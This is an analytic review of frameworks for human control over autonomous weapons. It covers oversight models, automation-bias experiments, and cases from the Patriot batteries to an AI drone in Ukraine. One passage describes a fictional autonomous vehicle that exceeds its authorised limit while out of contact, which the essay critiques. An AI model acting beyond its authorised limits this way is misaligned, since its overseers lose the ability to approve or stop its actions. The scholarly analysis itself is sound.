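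*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) arranges similar conditions by how they depend on each other. Awareness comes first and covers both the weapon and its surroundings. It informs "weaponeering", the choice of a weapon and settings to suit the target, and "context control", the limiting of the circumstances in which the weapon operates. Awareness and context control together make prediction possible, and accountability depends on the conditions before it. Awareness can fail because the controller is poorly trained, trusts the machine too much, or knows too little about where it is operating. This ordering can help an investigator trace a failure to its source. For example, if a crew chose a bad area of operation because they never learned that smoke interferes with the sensor, the fault lies in their awareness of the weapon.

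### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven started instead from the debate on free will and moral responsibility, where one influential view is that people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons. A weapon could be under human control in a similar sense if its behaviour responded to human reasons, whether or not anyone was steering it. They proposed two conditions for this kind of control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it, so that its actions can be traced back to that understanding.

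An ordinary anti-personnel mine can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition. The engineer who lays it may know how the fuse works and that killing a shepherd would be wrong. The mine would still explode under a shepherd, because it responds to weight and not to the engineer's reason for laying it, which was to stop enemy soldiers.

In the opposite failure, a weapon tracks the right reasons, but its conduct does not trace back to anyone's understanding. Suppose a loitering munition reliably breaks off its attack when a civilian approaches or a fighter lays down their weapon. Several contractors each built part of its software, and the army received it last week. Any commander who launches it is relying on luck, because nobody involved can explain what it reacts to or when it would fail.

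Under these conditions, control is different from having a person "in the loop". An operator who approves each strike without understanding how the software picks its targets does not satisfy the tracing condition, although somebody else might. A weapon that nobody supervises could in principle meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, since their account does not always require a person to have direct power over the machine.

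Tracking is the easier of the two conditions to test. Engineers can change one fact at a time in a trial, say by adding a child or a white flag, and see whether the weapon behaves differently. It is harder to decide whose reasons the weapon should track. The condition refers to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy the weapon, not those of the people who live where it will be used. A lot therefore depends on what counts as "relevant", because a weapon might faithfully reflect the priorities of a commander who cares little about civilians.

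Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio partly addressed this in 2019 by ranking human reasons according to their distance from the system's behaviour. A weapon might then respond to an operator's immediate intention and also to the norms of a company, society or state. This lets more than one agent exercise control at once, but the ranking does not determine who should prevail when an operator's intention and a society's norms conflict. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later derived properties that designers could build into AI systems. They cautioned that meaningful human control is "necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI", as Verdiesen notes.

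### A framework of nine blocks

Verdiesen considers control the wrong concept for a weapon that nobody can recall. Engineers and soldiers use the word to mean the ability to directly cause or prevent an outcome, which people lose once such a weapon is on its way. She adds that disciplines define control differently and that the literature on autonomous weapons has no consistent definition. She prefers the concept of oversight, which includes the institutions that supervise the people using the weapon. She published the Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework with Santoni de Sio and Dignum in 2020.

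The framework has three layers, each with its own idea of control. In the technical layer, control means a feedback loop in the machine that, like a thermostat, compares the result with the goal and corrects the difference. In the socio-technical layer, people work with the machine, and control means influencing what another agent does, for example through orders or sanctions. In the governance layer, institutions such as parliaments and courts supervise those people. The framework divides each layer into the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment, which gives nine blocks. Verdiesen and her co-authors filled these blocks first from the academic literature and then with the instruments the Dutch armed forces already use.

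| Block | What has to be in place | Dutch instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance, before | Supervision in advance, with clear roles for who answers to whom | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO, which sets tasks but gives no specifics on weapon use |
| 2. Governance, during | Oversight of the operation as it happens; the literature offered no mechanism | Targeting process, run by the military itself |
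| 3. Governance, after | A forum that can demand an account and impose sanctions | Published evaluation for parliament; sometimes a second review after five years |
| 4. Socio-technical, before | Operators who understand the weapon and set suitable limits | Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility |
| 5. Socio-technical, during | Operators who can follow what the weapon is doing and supervise it | Forward air controller, who can apply different levels of control over weapon release |
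| 6. Socio-technical, after | Operators who can inspect and account for what the weapon did | Report after each use of a weapon, sent through the military police to the public prosecutor |
| 7. Technical, before | Correct input from the operator | Weapon control status, which sets how freely a weapon may fire |
| 8. Technical, during | Feedback that compares results with goals | Guidance in some missiles; most weapons have no feedback after launch |
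| 9. Technical, after | Output, and the process behind it, that people can verify | Battle damage assessment |

The blocks depend on one another. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which determine how freely a weapon may fire. After an attack, the damage assessment goes into the report on the weapon's use, and these reports should inform the review of the mission. An error or omission at one point can weaken oversight elsewhere. For instance, if no independent body observes the operation, the forum that reviews it afterwards cannot confirm the armed forces' account of events.

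The framework also distinguishes three kinds of accountability gap, one for each layer. After an autonomous munition destroys an ambulance, for example, there is a technical gap if nobody can retrieve information about the machine's decisions. There is a socio-technical gap if an expert could interpret that information but the operators lack the skill or motivation to do so. There is a governance gap if the operators could explain what happened but no institution makes them, or their superiors, do so. Such an institution would also protect junior staff from taking the blame for their superiors' decisions.

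Separating the gaps helps because they need different remedies. A better data recorder would close the technical gap in the ambulance case, but it would achieve little if the crew could not read the data or the ministry refused to release it.

### What Dutch controls leave uncovered

For conventional weapons, the Dutch armed forces can fill every block, including the one the academic literature left empty. Their targeting process is a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's intent, through choosing targets and weapons, to carrying out the attack and assessing it. However, no independent institution monitors this process. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards.

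Verdiesen applies the framework to autonomous weapons and finds gaps in two blocks of the middle column. Block 2 has a governance gap because no independent institution oversees the weapon during deployment. Block 5 has a socio-technical gap because there is no means of controlling the specific actions the weapon takes. The second gap follows from what she calls executive autonomy, meaning that people set the goal and the machine chooses how to reach it. A forward air controller can withhold permission to release a bomb, but has no equivalent power over a weapon that chooses when to attack.

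Crewed bombers also fly without an independent monitor, so autonomy did not create the first gap. The Dutch targeting process would leave the same gap if every weapon had a pilot. Autonomy arguably makes the gap more serious, because there is no pilot to question after a bad strike. Verdiesen and her co-authors did not settle which body should do the monitoring. An outside observer would need live access to secret operations and, to affect an attack under way, the authority to halt it. Few defence ministries are likely to grant these voluntarily.

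The second gap depends partly on a definition. The framework follows a 2015 Dutch advisory report in defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one whose attack no human can stop after launch. The American definition also includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. For those weapons, block 5 is not empty, and the question is how well the operator supervises them. Verdiesen and her co-authors acknowledge this but doubt whether people could supervise such complex and fast systems effectively.

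Another weakness in the top row affects all weapons. The lessons of a mission review often fail to reach the next mandate, because individual countries conduct the reviews while the UN or NATO writes the mandate. The rules of engagement are easier to correct, since the military can revise them itself. Verdiesen recommends feeding the lessons back into the mandate, though she concedes that it is difficult to get one country's findings into a document that many countries negotiate.

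### Checking a machine without opening it

In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) added a method for filling the gaps. Andrea Aler Tubella and others had devised the method, called the Glass Box, in 2019 for intelligent systems in general. Verdiesen and colleagues use it to check what goes into the machine and what comes out, without examining the software inside. They explain that manufacturers often keep their software secret, and that the people responsible for oversight may not have the training to understand it. A method that ignores the software also works for many kinds of machine.

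The method has two main stages. In the interpretation stage, the people involved in a deployment translate a value into norms, then make the norms progressively more specific until they are testable requirements. Each step rests on a "counts as" relation, in which meeting a specific requirement counts, in a given context, as respecting the broader norm above it. In the observation stage, software or a person checks whether the machine and its operators met the requirements. A thorough check can delay operations, so the team may run it at random intervals or replace the requirement with one that is easier to observe.

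Verdiesen and colleagues tried the method on an unarmed military drone that flies a surveillance mission by itself. They assumed that the operator has no contact with it in flight, perhaps because the communications have failed or the enemy is jamming them. The drone has to remain in its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid a place where the enemy is using electronic warfare. They took these norms from existing Dutch military practice and did not ask anyone which values mattered. Lawfulness, which they call fundamental to any use of drones, can serve as the value behind the restricted zone. The chain then runs as follows:

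1. The drone should fly lawfully.
2. In this mission, flying lawfully means staying out of the restricted zone.
3. Before take-off, the planners must know the zone's boundaries and calculate a flight path that does not cross them.
4. After landing, an evaluator compares the path that the drone flew with the boundaries and with the planned path.
5. The evaluator records any crossing in a debrief report. A forum can use the report to hold the people responsible to account, and the planners can use it to change the requirements for the next flight.

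They also simulated the procedure on a computer as a Coloured Petri Net, a model in which tokens move from one state to the next as events occur. The simulated planners first check that they have a map and suitable weather. They then check the three location rules, and if the area's boundaries are missing, the process loops back to request them. Once the rules are satisfied, the planners calculate the path, seek approval and request a drone. After the flight, one check covers the location rules and another compares the actual path with the plan. Both results go into the debrief report.

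Verdiesen used this simulation as the technical part of her thesis. She had interviewed an applied researcher at a Dutch aerospace institute and two operators from the air force's drone squadron about how they plan, fly and evaluate missions. She concludes that researchers can translate values into observable norms, but still have to find out to what extent.

The simulation shows only that the procedure can be written as a consistent sequence in which planning stops if a boundary is missing and violations appear in the report. It cannot show how often real crews would follow the procedure under pressure, or whether a forum would act on the report. Verdiesen and colleagues called the simulation a toy example and said in 2021 that experts still had to evaluate it.

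A more basic problem is that the method was meant to fill two gaps that both concern what happens during deployment, but the drone case has checks only before and after the flight. Verdiesen and colleagues admit that nobody can detect a violation or intervene while the drone is in the air. Their general scheme places the observation stage during deployment and adds a review stage afterwards. This matches the framework better, but it needs a working connection to the weapon, which the drone case assumes is absent. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework to Ensure Accountability over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2022) reports that she then used value deliberation, a guided discussion among participants, to supply the missing first step of finding out which values matter.

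Errors would be more serious if the method were applied to weapons. After a surveillance drone strays into a restricted zone, its operators can correct the next flight, but a review cannot undo an unlawful killing. It would also be harder to check whether a weapon had met its requirements. A drone's flight path can be plotted on a map, but whether a man was surrendering may depend on a gesture that the weapon's camera barely caught. If nobody else was watching, most of the evidence about the weapon's behaviour comes from the weapon itself, and jamming that disrupts the mission could also corrupt that record.

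The Glass Box checks a weapon from the outside, without examining its internal workings. An evaluator can see whether the weapon kept to its limits, which reveals a good deal about whether it tracks human reasons. But these checks cannot establish that anyone has the technical understanding that the tracing condition requires. A weapon might stay within its limits on fifty flights for a reason that no longer holds on the fifty-first. The Glass Box is therefore a sensible minimum for a ministry that cannot inspect a supplier's code, but a poor substitute for inspecting the code when the ministry can.

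### Whether broad control dilutes the decision to attack

One worry about broad models is that they let governments claim control over an attack that nobody decided on. Suppose an army sends out the munition from the earlier example, which hunts for people with rifles. The army has a UN mandate, sets strict rules of engagement, marks out the area, and files a report with the prosecutor after each strike. Seven or eight of the nine blocks might contain reasonable measures even though no person had judged whether the people attacked were fighters.

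In 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic warned that people with only a limited oversight role could eventually have no part in the decision, as Verdiesen reports. She also cites a later warning that oversight might erode gradually until it becomes meaningless or even impossible.

One defence of the framework is that it does not treat paperwork as a substitute for supervision. Verdiesen and her co-authors mark block 5 as a gap even though the blocks before and after it contain Dutch instruments, and they say that a gap in one block causes problems in others. Looking only at the final decision can also mislead. If planners have given the operator a bad target list and twenty seconds to check it, a person still decides at the moment of attack but has very little control. A model that also covers the planners is more likely to reveal the real fault.

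But the framework does not specify how much each block must contain, or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The rifle-hunting munition fails at block 5 if every block has to reach a minimum, but could pass if a government may judge its controls as a total. Tracking and tracing have a similar gap, because neither condition sets a time by which a human must have made the decision. The models therefore do not prevent the dilution by themselves. To prevent it, whoever writes the rules would have to add a minimum level of control during the attack, and could reasonably make it stricter for a weapon aimed at people than for one that shoots down missiles.

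### Command instead of control

Some scholars would go further and drop the requirement that a person be able to step in. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the limits of attention. Some autonomous systems act faster than a person can follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle crossing the ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that the person watching stops paying attention. A swarm may have too many machines to follow at once. Training can speed up a soldier's reactions but not careful deliberation, so Devitt suggests deliberating beforehand.

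Devitt bases her proposal on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would set out what an autonomous system may and may not do during a period when nobody can intervene. To prepare, the commander would work through simulations, with fast operations slowed down and slow ones sped up to a pace people can follow. The commander would also need expert advice and enough skill in probability to judge the risks. Devitt insists that the choice be free and informed. If superiors showed the commander only the facts that suited their plans, the commander would not be morally responsible for the result.

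Devitt acknowledges that the medical example is weak. There is ample evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover what happens. War is at least as unpredictable. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind and that designers can restrict what it does, so it may be possible to plan acceptably for a limited set of functions. This seems right for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles, but it is much less convincing for a weapon that searches through a town.

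The comparison also fails on risk, because patients sign only for themselves. Devitt considers the objection that a commander who signs a directive is in no physical danger, and answers that commanders still risk legal responsibility and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the civilians under the weapon's flight path have not consented. Devitt contrasts her approach with the ICRC's 2021 position, which calls for effective human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. Even a carefully written directive cannot provide these when the weapon is out of contact.

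Hepworth and colleagues use the same term for a different idea, based on "mission command". In this approach, which NATO and many Western armies have adopted, a leader states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines. They argue that constant supervision requires a communications link that the enemy can attack, and loses the speed that makes autonomy attractive. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command, so a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment.

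They argue against a narrow version of meaningful human control, which they define as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not always require direct oversight or the ability to intervene, and their idea of a machine that tracks human reasons sounds much like one that keeps to a commander's intent. The difference between command and control is therefore partly a matter of vocabulary. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person must be able to stop an attack. The operational argument against requiring this has some force, since an enemy can jam the link on which an off switch depends. But the same risk could equally justify not deploying the weapon when the link is unreliable.

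Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a fictional autonomous ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly concealed route from three that the vehicle offers. The vehicle must report if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander receives word partway through and approves.

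Hepworth and colleagues treat this as evidence of the vehicle's competence, and for an ambulance it probably is the right outcome. But the scenario involves no use of force. A weapon that behaved the same way would exceed its authorised limit while out of contact, and its commander would endorse the attack after it had begun. This is what those who demand human control worry about most. A cautious army could instead program the weapon to break off an attack by default when it lost contact. The ambulance had no safe equivalent, because stopping would have endangered its passenger.

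The argument also relies too heavily on the story, which is fiction. In 2020 Robert Bunker assessed for the Association of the United States Army which principles of mission command could apply to machines. He decided that risk acceptance could and mutual trust could not, and gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues, citing the story and recent advances in AI, change the four mixed verdicts to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They agree with Bunker about trust, and would replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine. That confidence may be misplaced. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, and soldiers who mistake this for affection.

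They would also hold the military unit as a whole accountable instead of relying on one person's ability to override the machine. This reflects how armies work, and it spares the operator from taking the blame alone. But it could also spread responsibility across so many people that no identifiable person has to answer for a death, unless the unit's commander clearly does.

The proposal depends most of all on the machine understanding what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, usually with questionnaires, and that nobody has formalised or even defined the machine's side. An officer can question a lieutenant about an order before sending the platoon out. The fictional vehicle repeats its instructions back to the commander, but a correct repetition does not show what the software will do when a tree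 blocks the track.

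## Experiments and operational cases on human supervision

A person can have the authority to stop an attack and still have little influence over whether it happens. The American delegation to the Geneva talks gave the example of an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes that a weapon system recommends. The delegation said such an operator would exercise little, if any, judgement over the use of force (Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020).

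Experiments can show how often people accept a machine's mistakes, because the researchers know which advice was wrong. But no lives are at risk in them, and they mostly test people who receive advice, not people watching a weapon that acts by itself. Lives are at risk in cases from real wars, but what the operator saw and thought is often secret or disputed.

### Following a machine's mistakes

Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly hidden and visible for only 10 or 7 seconds. After they answered, a supposed team member usually recommended an identification,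 and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended partly on their background in the subject, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

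If the curve is right, a short introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to defer to it than no introduction. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with different backgrounds may have differed in other ways too. The fall at the top of the curve is also based on fairly few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

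The advice was often right, so changing an answer is not in itself a sign of automation bias. A better measure is whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people tell good advice from bad, which is more useful than making them more or less trusting overall.

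### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

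They measured the bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

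Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice.

That conclusion is doubtful because the analysis appears to count some agreement with the AI as rejection of its advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and the adviser was an AI in about 44% of rounds, which gives roughly 520 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. A cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting the AI's advice. The finding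 about wrong advice does not have this problem, since a cadet who switched to a wrong answer must have been following the AI.

Military training may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice, but the study cannot show that it does. The cadets were all volunteers from the US military academy at West Point, and in practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The statistical adjustments deal with some of these differences, but they cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of traits that lead people to apply to West Point and be admitted.

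The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which a supervisor acts on bad advice. Participants had no opportunity to make errors of omission, in which a supervisor fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Someone who supervises a weapon "on the loop" is especially exposed to errors of omission, because the attack goes ahead unless that person notices a problem and intervenes. The results are therefore more informative about operators who approve each strike.

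More reliable machines may make both kinds of supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone supervising a weapon that rarely makes mistakes may be badly prepared to catch the next one.

### How much of the outcome comes from the operator

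Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. They call this contribution causal responsibility, which is not the same as moral blame or legal liability. Their measure uses entropy, the information-theory measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and an outcome that is certain has none.

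Take a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator who makes the final decision. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and Z the outcome, either an attack or no attack. The operator's share of the responsibility is:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the operator always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and the share is 0. If the outcome does not depend on the recommendation, the share is 1.

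Suppose the machine recommends attacking in half of all cases and holding fire in the other half, and the operator overrides 5% of each kind of recommendation.

1. Attacks happen in half of all cases, since 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. H(Z) is therefore 1 bit.
2. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome correctly 95% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.286 bits.
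3. The operator's share is 0.286 / 1, or about 0.29.

The share rises quickly with the first few departures. The following values also assume that the machine recommends an attack half the time.

| How often the operator departs from the recommendation | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The measure captures how far the outcome varies independently of the machine, but not whether the operator has good reasons. At the bottom of the table, an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1, while one who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because the recommendation still predicts the outcome perfectly. An operator who catches exactly the 5% of recommendations that are wrong gets the same score as one who overrules 5% at random. An operator who carefully checks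 a machine that happens to be right every time scores 0, as does one who approves everything without looking.

The score also depends on the operator's powers and on the mission. If the operator in the example can only veto attacks, and vetoes 5% of them, the score falls to 0.14. If the operator can overrule recommendations both to attack and not to attack, but the machine recommends an attack in only 10% of cases, overruling it 5% of the time gives a score of 0.49. A regulator could not sensibly set one minimum score for all weapons, and operators could meet such a minimum by overruling the machine for no reason. The score is more useful for comparing two designs for the same task.

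Douer and Meyer used it to predict what a rational operator would do. In their model, the operator and the machine each have their own information about an object, and the operator knows how reliable the machine is. When the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. When the machine is three times as good, the operator's share is close to zero. The operator defers because the machine is usually right, not out of laziness or bias, so having the final say has little effect on the outcome.

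Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile" and may expose operators to blame for outcomes they barely influenced. The warning is fair for weapons whose operators can add nothing. But the score is an average over all cases, and a person may matter most in rare ones, such as a surrender that the designers did not foresee. The model also assumes stable conditions, which an enemy will try to disrupt.

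The calculations above assume that the operator and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. When they disagree greatly, the operator has reason to rely less on the machine. For example, an operator who cares far more about avoiding civilian deaths than the designers did would hold fire more often than the machine recommends. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, such a disagreement raised the operator's share from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, even though the machine was three times as good at recognising targets.

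Douer and Meyer's model gives the same score to an operator who must approve an attack and one who can only interrupt it, provided both use the same information. They conclude that the difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is not always as large as people think. However, the model does not account for time. If an operator is overwhelmed and does nothing, the attack stops when approval is required but goes ahead when the operator can only interrupt it.

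A laboratory study, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), compared the model's predictions with real behaviour. The participants' measured share of responsibility was close to the prediction in most conditions, except when less accurate participants used an accurate system. Participants also felt less responsible as the system improved. If soldiers react the same way, the people supervising the most capable weapons may feel the least responsible for what those weapons do. This could contribute to the socio-technical accountability gap, in which operators lack the skill or motivation to explain a weapon's conduct.

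### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

In 2003, during the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, in separate accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse. Their account cites the British defence ministry's 2004 accident report and a later study for the Center for a New American Security.

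This shows that having people in charge of the batteries did not stop the machine's error from killing people. It also suggests that the organisation had encouraged its operators to rely on the machine, so the operators may not deserve most of the blame. It is unclear from Horowitz and Kahn's short account whether the operators had enough time or independent information to notice the mistake.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement. Trusting the machine more might have saved the airliner, the opposite of what might have saved the aircraft that the Patriots shot down.

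### Machine-generated targets in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. The controversy is about how carefully people check the recommendations before acting on them. According to early press reports, operators had only seconds to assess a target generated by Lavender.

Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably incorrect. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and treat the wider controversy as outside their paper's scope, so it justifies caution about the reports but not dismissing them.

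Software proposed targets, and people were supposed to approve them. It has not been established how long a typical check took, what evidence the person saw or how often anyone rejected a recommendation. These details would show whether approval was a real decision.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made an important decision earlier, when they chose how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose they accepted recommendations that were right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 people the software marked as fighters, about 50 would be civilians. An analyst who had several minutes for each file but applied the same threshold might still approve most of those 50. More time would help only if the analyst also had other evidence and permission to demand greater certainty.

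Other armed forces face a similar pressure to speed up. The American Maven Smart System analyses images and other data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used it to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. With so few people, each person has many more recommendations to check unless the number of targets also falls, but neither case shows that anyone checked targets badly.

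### Drones that guide themselves in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both used drones that steer themselves in the last stretch of an attack. The operator selects a target and the software then guides the drone to it, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

As long as the software pursues the object that the operator chose, the drone does not select its own target and is not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition. The operator also makes that choice only a short time before the drone strikes. It is unclear from general descriptions of these drones whether an operator can still call off the attack after the software takes over, or what happens if the drone loses sight of its target. If it then selected a similar object nearby, it would raise the same problem as Tan's swarm hunting for scattered tanks.

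*The New York Times* reported on 24 August 2026 that a Russian drone with an experimental AI system had killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. They said that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that the AI chose the exact target when it arrived, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

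Some of the physical evidence comes from other drones. Rzeczpospolita recounts that reporters from the *Times* saw two that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed that the device in the newspaper's photograph was its product, but said it makes the computer for civilian use and does not sell it in Russia.

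The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reports in *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си при удар* that the wreckage from the July attack contained a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna for communicating with an operator. The missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because it could have been flying a programmed route. Ukrainian specialists found stronger evidence in an unencrypted module, from which they recovered computer code and images of terrain. They concluded that the system had learned to recognise and attack particular objects, including propane tanks.

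This is good evidence that Russia was testing drones that could select targets, but weaker evidence of what this drone did in its last seconds. The investigators also belong to one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

Accounts of the deaths also differ. Mediafax, in *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit*, notes that *The Guardian* reported only one death. 24 часа reports that the two men died later from their injuries, which may explain the difference. According to The Straits Times' *UN rights chief ‘horrified’ by reports of fully autonomous killer drones*, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council in September that he was "horrified" by the reports and also mentioned reports that Ukraine had field-tested such weapons.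 His statement did not independently confirm the reporting.

Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, people made part of the decision by choosing to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Unless the station was a military objective at the time, that choice was unlawful whatever the software did next. The software seems to have chosen which object at the station to hit, and then missed it. If the drone really had no link to an operator, nobody could have intervened at the end. A pilot watching through a camera might have seen people nearby and turned away, but might equally have attacked, since piloted drones also kill civilians. The case therefore does not show that a human at the controls would have prevented the deaths.

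### What might make supervision better

In experiments, some participants followed wrong advice from machines and others rejected correct advice. Both errors have also occurred in operations. Patriot crews made the first when they fired on friendly aircraft, and the crew of the *Vincennes* made the second when they overruled a correct identification. Training operators simply to be more suspicious of machines would therefore reduce the first kind of error but probably increase the second.

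Experiments and operational cases differ on where the fault lies. An experiment tests one person who is free to accept or reject the advice, whereas in the Patriot accidents, and perhaps in Gaza, superiors had already decided how far to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if an army's procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's, not the operator's. A well-trained cadet who joins such a unit may do no better than anyone else. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

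The experiments probably also make supervision look easier than it is, because participants could see the aircraft for themselves and had to answer before they saw the advice. An operator whose screen shows only the machine's conclusion has nothing to compare it with, and one who sees the recommendation first has not formed an opinion that might conflict with it. Requiring operators to record their own assessment before seeing the recommendation could be an easy safeguard, but neither experiment compared this with showing the recommendation first.

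The evidence on training is encouraging but only correlational. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians did, and in the larger survey, among less confident participants, those who knew more about AI used its advice better. Neither study randomly assigned people to receive training. A randomized trial of soldiers who already operate weapons would show whether the training works and whether a short course is worse than none.

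Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the adviser described this way was no more likely to be right.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective interface designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Similarly, in Douer and Meyer's model, an operator contributes most when they have information that the machine lacks. A separate camera or a report from soldiers near the target could provide it.

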